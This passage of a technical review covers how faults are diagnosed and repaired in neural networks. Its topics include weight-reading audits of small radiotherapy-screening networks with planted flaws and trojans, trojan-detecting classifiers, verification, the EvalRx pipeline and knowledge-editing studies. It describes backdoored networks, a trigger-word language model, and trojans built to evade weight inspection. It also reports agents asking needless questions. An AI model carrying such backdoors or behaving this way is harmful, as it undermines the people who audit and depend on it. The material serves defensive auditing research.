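| Qwen2.5-3B | "Paris", 3 of 24 | "Paris", 3 of 24 |

Jeong explains the three outcomes by how well each base model could already retrieve the fact. In this account, tuning had to build a new and fragile mechanism in Gemma, strengthened a weak one in Llama and left a strong one in Qwen almost unchanged. This is plausible, but it gives a separate explanation for each of the three models, made after the results were known and based on a single prompt. The Gemma comparison is also uneven because it sets the stability of "a" against that of "Paris".

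The better-supported finding is that some weak points remain after tuning. Disabling the first MLP block in Llama lowered the relevant logit by 17.6 before tuning and 17.4 after, and disabling the first attention block in Qwen lowered it by 18.3 before and 18.1 after. Jeong notes that the scans had already identified MLP blocks as dominant in Llama and attention blocks in Qwen. But one of those scans measures importance by disturbing components and recording the change in output, so it is unsurprising that disabling the most important component does the most damage.

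Jeong writes that Neural MRI "cannot diagnose a model" without information about its behaviour, instructions and history. The predictive claim would be much stronger if he scanned a fourth family of models, predicted which components would fail after tuning, and only then tested the tuned version on a range of prompts.

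## Looking for faults in the weights alone

A network's internal activity depends on its input, so a diagnosis based on that activity can miss faults that the tested inputs don't trigger. But a network's weights and architecture together fully determine its behaviour on every input, including inputs that no dataset contains, as Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*. Sometimes an auditor has only the weights and architecture. A hospital may receive a model without its training data, and *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) notes that fine-tuning data is often undisclosed or too large to analyse.

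A fault can lie entirely in the weights and still be very hard to see there, because it may consist of small contributions to the sums that many units compute. The clearest successes so far have been with very small networks.

### A radiotherapy protocol with planted flaws

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, tested whether a language model could find known faults by reading weights. They trained small networks to screen requests for radiotherapy plans for head and neck cancer. Each request sets goals and limits for radiation doses, measured in gray (Gy). Some requests are impossible to satisfy, and the network should send those to a physicist and the rest to automated planning. The written protocol sends a request to a physicist if at least one of four rules applies:

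- Cap rule: the dose that 95% of the tumour region must receive is higher than the maximum that the request allows in that region.
- Jaw rule: part of the jawbone lies inside the tumour region and can't be spared. A plan may leave at most 5% of the region below the required dose, so any jawbone beyond that 5% must receive the full dose. The rule applies if this comes to more than 0.1 cubic centimetres and the required dose is above the limit for the jaw.
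- Cord rule: the limit for the spinal cord is below the lowest dose that the patient's anatomy allows.
- Missing-structure rule: the request sets a goal for a structure that is absent from the patient's planning data.

Suppose the tumour region measures 200 cubic centimetres, including 15 cubic centimetres of jawbone. Five per cent of the region is 10 cubic centimetres, so at least 5 cubic centimetres of jawbone must receive the full dose. If the tumour needs 66 Gy and the jaw limit is 55 Gy, no plan can satisfy the request.

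The main networks had eight inputs, two hidden layers of 16 units and one output, for a total of 433 adjustable numbers. Nusrat and Nusrat trained three networks for each of six planted flaws, and three more with no planted flaw.

Four of the flaws were confounds, each of which hid one rule behind another. In the training data for the jaw confound, every request that broke the jaw rule also broke the cap rule. A network could get all of these examples right by checking only the cap, and would then approve requests that broke the jaw rule alone. To create a shifted threshold, the researchers used labels from an outdated cord rule, which applied only if the limit was more than 3 Gy too low. The last flaw was a trojan, triggered by a tumour region between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. When the region was that size, the training labels approved requests with a missing structure.

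Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, then audited each network without knowing which flaw it had, if any. It received the protocol, the weights and a description of the inputs, but had no data or tools and could not run code. It had to decide whether the network followed the protocol, state when it didn't, and propose the fewest weight changes that would correct it. Nusrat and Nusrat tested every claim and repair on about 420,000 artificial requests.

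### Reading a shifted threshold

The shifted cord threshold shows how weights can reveal a fault directly. The network receives each dose in scaled form, as (dose − 50)/10. Suppose a unit in the first layer has a weight of w on the lowest achievable cord dose, a weight of −w on the requested cord limit, and a constant b. Before the unit's fixed function, the sum is

w × (lowest − 50)/10 − w × (limit − 50)/10 + b = w × (lowest − limit)/10 + b

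The units are ReLUs, so this one outputs zero until the sum becomes positive. If w is positive, that happens when

lowest − limit > −10b/w

The left side is the deficit, the amount by which the requested limit is below what is achievable. If w = 2 and b = −0.6, the unit switches on at a deficit of −10 × (−0.6)/2 = 3 Gy. A limit 2 Gy too low would then leave the unit off, although the protocol sends that request to a physicist. Changing b to 0 would make the unit switch on at a deficit of 0.

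In the three networks with the shifted threshold, the earliest unit of this kind switched on at 2.5 to 2.7 Gy. In every other network that had such a unit, the earliest one switched on at 0.03 Gy or less. Claude's answers show that it calculated these switching points. It gave the shift as about 3 Gy in all three networks, and it also checked conclusions by calculating the network's score by hand for chosen requests.

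### Detection, false alarms and simpler methods

Claude correctly diagnosed 16 of the 18 flawed networks, including all 15 with a confound or a shifted threshold.

| Planted flaw | Diagnosed from the weights | Numbers changed in each successful repair | Found by black-box testing | Found by a simple weight statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap rule hidden | 3 of 3 | 3, 3, 39 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
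| Jaw rule hidden | 3 of 3 | 21, 24, 53 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Cord rule hidden | 3 of 3 | 5, 4, 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Missing-structure rule hidden | 3 of 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Cord threshold shifted by 3 Gy | 3 of 3 | 3, 1, 2 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Trojan | 1 of 3 | 1 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Claude was much worse at recognising healthy networks. Of the five it audited, including two from a pilot study, it judged only two healthy without being forced to answer. The researchers asked for an immediate verdict if an audit ran for 45 minutes or reached its output limit twice. When asked this way, Claude judged a third network healthy but called its answer tentative. It reported a nonexistent flaw in the fourth, and its proposed repair made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. It never reached a verdict on the fifth. A safety filter interrupted five of the eight audits of healthy networks,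 so the conditions were worse than for most of the flawed networks.

Four of the five healthy networks also made between one and seven errors each on the test requests. The task was to decide whether a network followed the protocol for every request, so the correct answer for those four was strictly no. It is reasonable to call a network healthy if it makes a handful of errors in about 420,000 requests, but that is a judgement about how much error is acceptable.

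Nusrat and Nusrat also checked whether Claude could have guessed the flaws from the protocol. Without the weights, Claude picked the jaw rule as the most likely problem in all three attempts. It expected the network to send too many of these requests to a physicist, but the planted flaw made the network send too few. With the weights, Claude named the correct rule in all nine networks where one of the other three rules was hidden. This is good evidence that the diagnoses came from the weights. But all four false claims in the study blamed the jaw rule, so Claude may have fallen back on its guess when an audit went badly.

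The confounds were also easy to find without a language model. If a network has never needed an input, its weights on that input tend to be small. One can measure them with the column norm, which for input j is

√(W₁ⱼ² + W₂ⱼ² + … + W₁₆ⱼ²)

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight from input j to unit i in the first layer. Nusrat and Nusrat averaged this over the inputs specific to each rule and picked the rule with the lowest average. This identified the hidden rule in all 20 networks with a confound, including the pilot networks and some larger ones. It found none of the shifted thresholds, but the switching points found all three. The researchers chose both statistics knowing which flaws they had planted, whereas Claude had to decide for itself what to look for. The column-norm statistic also always names some rule, so it can't clear a healthy network.

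Black-box testing was faster than reading the weights, taking two to three minutes per network rather than minutes to tens of minutes. In these tests, Claude could choose up to 150 requests and see the network's scores for them, but not its weights. It found all four confounds, the shifted threshold and one of the three trojans, and correctly judged one healthy network.

Running the networks on requests with known correct answers was faster still. A program checked all 21 networks against the protocol in 0.4 seconds and separated every flawed network from the healthy ones. It did so even without requests from the trojan's trigger range, because the trojan networks made 354 to 473 errors outside that range, compared with 0 to 3 for the healthy networks. Without those requests, the program might have missed a trojan that caused fewer errors outside its trigger range.

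### Small repairs

Claude removed the flaw from all 16 networks it had diagnosed, changing a median of three of the 433 numbers. Fourteen of the repairs introduced no new errors on the test requests, and the other two introduced 2 and 18. For the shifted threshold, Claude changed only the constants of one to three units. For most of the confounds, it built a detector for the missing rule out of existing units. Random changes of the same number and size left an average error of 51% on the requests affected by the flaw, so the choice of weights mattered.

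Fine-tuning on 200,000 correctly labelled requests also repaired every network, including all three with trojans. With the networks' original training schedule, it took about three seconds and made a median of three previously correct decisions wrong. But it changed 432 or 433 of the numbers, whereas a physicist could inspect a change to three numbers. Fine-tuning also needs correct labels, which were easy to produce here because the protocol could be written as a program.

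Some of Claude's repairs used weights as large as 20 million. Every repair with weights of 100,000 or more failed when the network ran in 16-bit arithmetic, a less precise format that often makes networks faster. In most of these cases, the score became undefined and every request went to automated planning, including the impossible ones.

In the pilot study, four networks with the jaw confound also had an accidental flaw. They approved 24% to 28% of the requests whose only problem was a missing structure. Claude found and repaired the jaw flaw in all four but did not report the accidental one, so finding one fault does not show that an audit has found them all.

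### Larger networks and familiar guesses

Nusrat and Nusrat followed up *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post by Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues published in November 2026. According to Kundu's (2026) summary in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Takehi and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of four game-playing networks, and it identified all four games without using tools. It also repaired a network that steered a simulated car into a ramp, where the car stalled. After Astra changed 3.5% of the weights, the car succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

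Astra failed on a pair of much larger networks, two versions of a language model with 270 million weights. One version had learned to agree with the user's suggestions, and Astra never identified it from the weights alone in four attempts. When Astra could see the models' attention patterns on prompts that it wrote, it identified the agreeable model in all three pairs tested. In the post's best-known result, Astra edited a small language model and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%, but this also depended on running the model. The edit mostly stopped the model from repeating itself until it ran out of space.

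Kundu repeated the 270-million-weight test with Claude Opus 5.5 on newly trained pairs, and it picked the agreeable model in six of six attempts. Claude could run calculations on the weights but could not run the model. For each attention head, it multiplied the matrices that determine what the head copies, and measured how strongly the head would pass on answer labels such as "A" or "B". Late heads in one model copied these labels more strongly, as expected if it repeats the user's suggestion. The result is promising, but there were only three pairs, and guessing would get all three right one time in eight. Kundu had also supplied the table that links words to the model's internal numbers, and half the training data used answer labels, which probably made the difference unusually easy to see.

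A correct answer can also come from recognising a familiar type of network. Kundu trained networks on four standard control tasks and padded them all to eight inputs and four outputs. Those are the dimensions of LunarLander, a well-known task, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, showed the same problem with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten categories are vehicles and animals in a standard order. After he rearranged the outputs, Claude still found the two groups in the weights. But it named the categories by the standard order, so every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong.

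Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, found that reading a game network mostly means reading its first layer. Each input in these networks stands for one type of object in one square of the board, so people can also see where things happen from a heat map of the first layer's weights. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games, Astra recovered the layout of the board but missed most of the rules. In a game about hitting moles, it located the holes but wrongly inferred that the player collects a mole by stepping on it.

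Astra was also tested on language models with 190 million weights, some of which had been trained to write gibberish after a particular word. Without running any code, Astra picked out the faulty model in 10 of 10 runs when the harmful examples were mixed in throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when they came at the end, which is not clearly better than chance. It never found the trigger word or described the behaviour correctly. Its evidence in the successful runs was that a few rare tokens had been trained in one model and not the other. This can show a developer which of two models is suspicious, but not what the fault is.

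Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested whether seeing the weights helps. They trained networks on simulated patients with a type of bleeding around the brain and planted unusual relationships between the inputs and the risk of death. Without tools, Astra recovered these relationships reliably in networks with 353 weights, but not in networks with 3,457. With a tool for running calculations, it recovered them in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. It did equally well when the tool gave it only the network's predictions.

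One of their networks underestimated the risk for women farmers over 65, because the training labels left out many deaths in that group. With the calculation tool, Astra found the group in all six runs, including three without access to the weights. A short search program found it too, in under a second, but put the age boundary at 70.

These results suggest that for many faults, being able to run tests matters more than access to the weights. But Liu and Yang's networks had few inputs, and the planted relationships affected many patients. The best reason to read weights is to find behaviour that almost no input triggers, and language models have so far done poorly at that task. Black-box testing found one of the radiotherapy trojans only under a standard that included dense sampling of the trigger range, and such sampling requires knowing where the range is.

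### Spectral statistics

WeightWatcher, an open-source tool based on work by Martin and Mahoney, measures general properties of the weights without using any data. It treats the weights W of each layer as a matrix and calculates the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which describe how strongly the layer amplifies signals in different directions. In a random matrix, the eigenvalues stay within a limited range. Training tends to produce some much larger ones, and WeightWatcher fits a power law to them:

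ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α)

Here ρ(λ) is how common eigenvalues of size λ are, and the fit covers only those above a chosen minimum. Doubling λ makes eigenvalues a quarter as common if α is 2 and a sixteenth as common if α is 4, so a smaller α means more very large eigenvalues. According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), users of the tool associate values between 2 and 4 with a well-trained layer, values below 2 with overfitting, and values above 4 with a layer that has learned little.

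*Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) describes nearly 10,000 weight matrices from more than 50 network designs. The value of α was between 2 and 4 for 70% to 80% of them, and below 2 for another 10% to 20%. This is good evidence that the pattern is common, but a value below 2 is hard to interpret as a fault because many layers of published networks have values that low.

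To compare whole networks, researchers combine the layers into a single number, given in *Heavy-Tailed Regularization of Weight Matrices in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) as

weighted alpha = Σ αₗ log λ_max,ₗ

where the sum runs over the layers l and λ_max,ₗ is the largest eigenvalue of each. The 2023 paper found that a lower weighted alpha went with higher test accuracy during training. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, report that such measures have been strong predictors for image networks, provided that one compares networks within the same group. They also acknowledge that the measures have lacked a rigorous statistical justification.

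Wilson and colleagues propose one, based on the final layer alone. With the best choice of one setting, their score is

½ log(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues) + constant

and a lower score should mean a better model. If the eigenvalues are 1 and 9, the arithmetic mean is 5 and the geometric mean is 3, so the ratio is 5/3. The score predicted quality well for image networks and for two families of language models. However, the derivation assumes that the network fits its training data perfectly, and they note that large language models often don't. Mahoney is also one of the paper's authors, so it is not an independent assessment of his approach.

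Spectral statistics are useful for comparing models or finding layers that need more training, but they are little help in identifying specific faults. A network that recognises lipstick from the wrong part of the face could have learned that shortcut thoroughly, and its α might look normal.

### Classifiers trained to find trojans

Another approach is to train a classifier on the weights of many networks, some with trojans and some without. The simplest version puts all of a network's weights into one long list θ and calculates

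score = a · θ + c

where training chooses the list a and the constant c so that networks with trojans score higher. Nusrat and Nusrat cite work by Huster and colleagues (2024), who detected trojans with linear classifiers on raw weights, without running the networks. A positive result is a testable claim that a trojan exists, but the score alone doesn't identify the trigger. The classifier also needs many example networks, and it may miss a kind of trojan that the examples don't include.

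Another difficulty is that different weights can compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the order of the weights but not the outputs, so a simple linear classifier applied to the weights may give a different score. Language models can sometimes handle such changes. When Liu and Yang reordered the hidden units of two small networks and reversed the signs of half of them, Astra still recovered the same relationships.

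*Weight Oracles* (2026) describes a language model with three billion weights that its developers trained to read other networks. They began by teaching it to calculate the output of a small transformer from its weights. At first it learned a shortcut, taking the needed values from the input and ignoring the weight matrices. After the developers broke the calculation into steps, it reached 99.0% accuracy on transformers it had not seen. Nusrat and Nusrat report that models of this kind have also detected trojans in small networks.

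A detector that examines only the weights cannot guarantee that a network is safe. Nusrat and Nusrat cite work by Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) and Draguns and colleagues (2024) on trojans designed so that no efficient inspection of the weights will reveal them. The weights still determine what the trojan does, but finding the trigger would take an impractical amount of computation.

### Formal verification

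For a small network with an exact specification, formal verification can either prove that the network meets the specification on every allowed input or find an input on which it fails.

A program can search the radiotherapy networks' weights for faults because each ReLU unit is either on or off. With 32 hidden units, there are at most 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations. Within any one combination, the network's score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The protocol's rules are also simple inequalities, so the program can determine whether any possible request breaks a rule and still receives a score that sends it to automated planning. Verification programs rule out large groups of combinations at once instead of checking each one separately.

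Nusrat and Nusrat think a verifier would probably have done better than Claude on networks this small, though they didn't run one. It could have settled the cases Claude found hardest, including the trojans. Unless the specification allowed a few mistakes, it would also have rejected at least four of the five healthy networks, because ordinary tests had already found errors in them. Related methods search for the smallest change to the weights that removes a failure.

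The computation needed for verification grows quickly with the size of the network, and verification requires a specification that a computer can check. The radiotherapy protocol provides one, but nobody can write down exact conditions on the pixels of a photograph that are true only when a person is wearing lipstick. A verifier could still prove something narrower about a lipstick classifier, such as that no small change to a particular photograph will alter its answer.

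## Testing a diagnosis and repairing the network

A suspicion about a network becomes a diagnosis when it passes a test it could have failed. Slice discovery, probes and readings of the weights mostly supply suspicions, which can be reasonable and still wrong. Lee and colleagues give an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Researchers found that a model could often get the right answer on a popular dataset after seeing only one of the two sentences, which suggested that models trained on the dataset were ignoring the other. But in 2022, Srikanth and Rudinger showed that models trained on both sentences do not necessarily rely on this shortcut, even though the dataset allows it.

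### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive findings

Lee and colleagues require a finding to be reproducible and predictive as well as falsifiable. A finding is reproducible if the method identifies the same mechanism on repeated runs and on inputs unlike those that suggested it. As a failure of reproducibility, they cite a feature for refusing requests that a sparse autoencoder found in a model's activity on chats but that did not carry over to web text. A finding is predictive if it lets researchers specify what the network will do under untested conditions.

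Their translation example, in which the neuron that determines the Spanish article could encode either "doctor" or "male", shows why prediction matters. Both readings are falsifiable, and both are reproducible on sentences that resemble the training data. They differ only in what they predict for sentences in which profession and gender come apart:

| Sentence | If the neuron encodes "doctor" | If the neuron encodes "male" |
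|---|---|---|
| The doctor lost his keys | Active | Active |
| The doctor lost her keys | Active | Inactive |
| The teacher lost his keys | Inactive | Active |
| The teacher lost her keys | Inactive | Inactive |

The two middle sentences can also reveal interpretations that nobody had proposed. If the neuron is active for both, it may respond to either property alone, and if it is active for neither, it may respond only to the two together.

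Even a clear result would not fully show whether the translation is biased. The original sentence, "The doctor lost a stethoscope", contains no information about gender, so if the neuron encodes "male", something else must have activated it. The network could default to the masculine in general, or it could associate the word "doctor" with men, which would be the same bias at an earlier step. Replacing "doctor" with other professions in the original sentence would help distinguish these explanations, since a general default should produce the masculine for all of them.

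### From probing to a frozen hypothesis

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) build this kind of testing into EvalRx, an open-source system in which AI agents diagnose and repair other models in five stages: probing, exploration, diagnosis, verification and repair.

In the probing stage, the system runs a model on a set of labelled questions and records which answers are wrong. It then measures other properties of each case, such as whether rewording the question or hiding part of an image changes the answer. If it has access to the model's internals, it can also measure things like attention. If no existing measurement suits a suspected fault, an agent can write a program to make a new one.

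False findings are most likely in the exploration stage, because the system makes many comparisons while looking for measurements that correlate with errors. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 harmless slices and flags any with a p-value below 5%. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the slice is no worse than the rest. About 50 of the harmless slices will be flagged by chance. If there were also 20 faulty slices and the test caught them all, about 70% of the flagged slices would still be harmless.

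EvalRx therefore applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among all findings. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the largest k that satisfies

p(k) ≤ (k/m) × q

where p(k) is the k-th smallest p-value, m is the number of tests and q is the acceptable share of false findings. The k smallest p-values then count as findings. Suppose q is 5% and five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three count. The fourth would have passed an uncorrected test, but it is above its limit of 0.04. Among 1,000 slices, a lone finding would need a p-value of 0.00005 or less.

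The correction works only if m includes every comparison the researchers made, including those they dropped. It also can't help if a method finds patterns in networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction, the scans appeared to show brain activity related to the people's emotions. The paper demonstrates something similar with a language model with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, parts of the model's activity correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe could predict this to some extent. A correction would remove the weak correlations, but other false findings are well above chance. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights and checking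 that the trained network gives a clearly stronger result.

In the diagnosis stage, EvalRx writes down one to three hypotheses and freezes them before testing. Liu and colleagues give the example of a claim that an audio model makes too little use of short sounds. They don't count this as a diagnosis until it comes with a test. Each frozen hypothesis has five parts, which for this claim might be:

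- The mechanism: the model gives too little weight to sounds shorter than half a second.
- A rule that a program can use to select the relevant cases: questions whose answer depends on such a sound.
- The expected effect and its direction: playing the sound for longer should make the answers more accurate.
- The test: what to measure, which statistical test to use, and the smallest effect that counts, such as 10 percentage points.
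- The required grade of evidence: an observed association, or the result of a controlled change.

### Verification and the repair ladder

In the verification stage, the system runs the frozen test. It marks a hypothesis as supported if the effect has the predicted direction, is large enough and remains significant after correction for multiple tests. It marks the hypothesis as refuted if the evidence contradicts the prediction, and as inconclusive otherwise.

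The repair stage has four levels. The system begins with the lowest level that could address the fault and moves up if that fails.

| Level | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The input | A prompt that tells the model to copy words exactly |
| 2 | The program around the model | A second call in which the model checks its first answer |
| 3 | Internal activity while the model runs | Steering, or a shift in attention |
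| 4 | The weights | Fine-tuning, which needs human approval |

Only the fourth level changes the network permanently. A prompt may stop a fault from appearing, but the fault remains in the weights and could return when someone uses the model without that prompt.

In one run, a small language model sorted 12.0% of a set of word lists correctly. EvalRx took 44 measurements, passed 15 to statistical screening and kept seven after correcting for multiple comparisons. The strongest finding was the model's sensitivity to changes in wording that preserved the meaning (p = 0.0000015), which would have remained significant even after a correction for all 44 measurements. All three of the system's hypotheses, about repetition, sensitivity to wording and unstable output, were supported. A prompt requiring exact copying then raised accuracy on unseen lists to 25.6%, fixing 22 answers and breaking five.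 If the prompt had made no difference, fixes and breakages would have been equally likely, and a result this favourable would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

Liu and colleagues tested EvalRx on four models for each of three kinds of task: text, images and audio. Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations, by 1.4 to 10.9 percentage points and by 5.8 points on average. Most combinations covered several tasks, and accuracy rose in 30 of the 36 model-task pairs. The lack of losses across the 12 combinations is less remarkable because EvalRx keeps the original model if a repair fails the final comparison, so a bad repair counts as no change.

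### Hypotheses tested on the data that suggested them

EvalRx's evidence for its diagnoses is weaker than its evidence for its repairs. By default, it tests a hypothesis on the same cases it used to form that hypothesis. Users can set aside separate cases for this test, but Liu and colleagues did not in their experiments.

Freezing a hypothesis prevents anyone from adjusting the test after seeing the result, but the hypothesis may already fit a chance pattern in the data. In the earlier example of 50 false findings among 1,000 harmless slices, all 50 would pass again if the researcher repeated the same test on the same data, but only two or three would pass on new data. The multiple-testing correction reduces the number of false findings that reach this stage. Tests that alter the inputs and run the model again are also less vulnerable to chance patterns, because they produce new answers.

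Liu and colleagues explain that each slice contains few examples, so a separate test set would often be too small to confirm a real effect. In pilot runs, testing on separate data left them with fewer supported hypotheses to guide repairs. The difficulty is real, but some hypotheses that failed on separate data may have failed because they were wrong. Liu and colleagues did reserve unseen cases for the final check of each repair, so they can be much more confident that a repair works than in their explanation of why it works.

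A repair can work even when testing supports no diagnosis. In one audio run, none of the hypotheses was supported, and the test refuted the idea that the model was answering from expectations about language instead of from the sound. Yet making the model verify its answer before committing to it raised accuracy on unseen cases from 43.0% to 60.2%. Liu and colleagues rightly report this as a repair whose mechanism is unresolved. They leave for future work a comparison with agents that search for repairs directly, on the same budget but without a diagnosis, so it's unclear how much the diagnoses contributed to the gains.

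### What a successful repair proves

Retraining can remove a fault without any diagnosis, so a successful repair does not prove that the diagnosis behind it was correct. The repairs that changed three numbers in the radiotherapy networks were stronger evidence, because random changes of the same size did not work. In language models, even a successful change at a precise location may be weak evidence of where the network stores information.

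In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption that the best place to edit a fact is where the network stores it. They used GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, and 652 facts that it could complete correctly. For each fact, they estimated where the model stored it and then measured how well an edit worked at different layers.

To locate a fact, the researchers used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the model's representation of the subject, so that the model usually no longer gave the right answer, and then restored the original activity in five neighbouring MLP layers. The tracing effect is the share of the right answer's lost probability that this restores. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 originally and 0.001 with noise, so raising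 it to 0.462 would give an effect of 0.5.

They edited the facts with ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix in one layer to replace a true answer with a chosen false one. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. If the assumption were right, edits should have worked better where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero.

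| Used to predict the success of an edit | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures may understate how much tracing can explain, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation within most layers. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

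Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a fact builds up over many layers, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They still think causal tracing shows where the model carries the information while processing a prompt, but they treat where to intervene as a separate question. They tested short English prompts about simple facts on two models, both small by current standards.

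*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tests whether a successful edit can at least confirm a location. Wang and Veitch used a model with seven billion weights and questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Following earlier work, they used probes to choose the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. Simple steering at these heads made the model more truthful, while steering at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This difference seemed to be good evidence that the chosen heads were special.

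But the simple method had not found the best edit at either set of heads. When Wang and Veitch used training to search for it, edits at random heads were often as good as edits at the chosen ones, and about as good as training without restricting it to particular heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five were each sufficient on their own, and none of the five had scored well with the probes. A comparison with random locations is therefore convincing only if the researcher puts as much effort into optimising the random edits as the chosen ones.

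The same caution applies to interventions on activity. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that a module's activity can be important to a behaviour that the module's own weights do not implement. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) finds that blocking certain connections in the first third of a model's layers accounts for most of the improvement on a task, but it explicitly does not conclude that the original fault began there.

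### When location helps

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agreed that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but replied that how useful a location is depends on how it was found. In their account, methods that trace effects on the output tend to find the parts that extract a fact and put it into words, and editing those parts leaves the stored fact largely intact. They instead looked for the layers that add the fact to the model's representation of the subject. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, these were the layers where a probe's accuracy rose sharply.

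Guo and colleagues edited three models' facts about which sports 16 or 64 athletes play, then tested the edits with multiple-choice questions, a format they had not used for the editing. Edits in the lookup layers carried over to this format more than 40 percentage points better than the alternatives. They also retrained the edited models on the original facts for half of the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits in the lookup layers. The retraining result comes from a single task, because on the others the facts were either too easy or too hard to recover whichever layers they had edited.

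Researchers normally can't check a location directly in studies like these, because nobody knows where a model has stored a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by choosing the location in advance. They trained models with about one billion and seven billion weights on personal details of invented people, and restricted the updates for each group of people to its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied methods for removing information and measured whether these changed the weights assigned to that information, using a precision score where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

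When Boglioni and colleagues removed email addresses from the smaller model, the best existing method erased them almost as well as a method that knew the correct weights, judging by the outputs. But its precision was only 0.515, compared with 0.915 for the informed method. After further training on other personal data, the model edited with the informed method leaked the fewest email addresses. For numerical details such as phone numbers, the two methods were equally resistant to this leakage. Scattered individual weights are an unusually difficult target, and the researchers acknowledge that ordinary training may not store information so locally. Their results still show that a model can stop giving an answer after changes that mostly miss the weights that store it.

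The benefit of targeting also varies between models. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) studied agents that ask needless questions. For example, an agent told to send the draft addressed to Sam asks which draft, although there is only one. In each of five model families, they found a direction in the internal activity that controlled whether the agent asked or acted. Changing the activity along this direction made the agents act in 72% to 100% of new cases where they would otherwise have asked a needless question.

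Zavattari and colleagues then set criteria for success and fine-tuned each model on corrected examples in two ways, changing either all layers (ordinary fine-tuning) or only those around the point where the direction took effect (targeted fine-tuning). In Qwen2.5-3B, targeted fine-tuning passed in all three runs, while ordinary fine-tuning failed because the model also stopped asking some necessary questions. In three other families, targeted fine-tuning failed every time and ordinary fine-tuning passed in all but one run. In the fifth family, targeted fine-tuning passed in one of three runs. The researchers twice wrote down a rule for predicting which method would succeed, and both rules failed.

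A diagnosis can also rule out a repair, even if it doesn't identify the best one. Their probes showed that in four of the five families, the internal activity usually marked the request as clear even when the agent asked a needless question. In the two families where the researchers altered this signal, the change had almost no effect on the decision to ask. Training these models to detect ambiguity better, the repair one would expect to need, would therefore have targeted something that already worked.

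Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, suggest choosing an intervention by trying a weak version first. Across 3,000 questions, measures of how clearly a direction encoded an answer did little to predict whether steering along it would work. The response to a small change predicted the effects of larger changes much better than those measures did.

### Side effects and finished diagnoses

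A repair can look perfect if it is tested only on the original fault. After targeted fine-tuning, one of Zavattari and colleagues' models acted correctly on all 100 clear requests, but it had stopped asking questions altogether and so also acted on all 100 ambiguous ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes an intervention that raised accuracy on multilingual mathematics questions but often made the model reply in the wrong language. The intervention lowered the share of answers that were both correct and in the requested language.

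Damage can also spread to unrelated abilities. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such interventions, cites work in which changing very few neurons substantially harmed a model's general language ability. Jing and colleagues checked for damage to closely related knowledge and to general abilities. In their main study, the best type of direction changed the intended answer without such damage in 12.3% of cases, compared with 8.9% for random directions.

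Some apparent faults in a network come from the software that runs it. Zavattari and colleagues first planned to study agents that repeated a question after the user had answered it, which happened in 45% to 67% of cases across three models. The program that ran the agents had not shown them their own earlier question. Once it did, the repetition disappeared in both of the models they retested. Fine-tuning might have hidden this problem, but could also have discouraged the agents from asking again when they needed to.

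The procedure below draws on these cases. Its last two steps apply only to repairs, because a diagnosis can be correct before anyone has found a working repair.

1. Write down the fault, the inputs it affects and a result that would refute the diagnosis before running the test.
2. Rule out causes outside the network, such as wrong labels or information missing from the prompt.
3. Correct for every comparison made along the way. If the finding concerns internal activity, repeat the analysis on a network with random weights.
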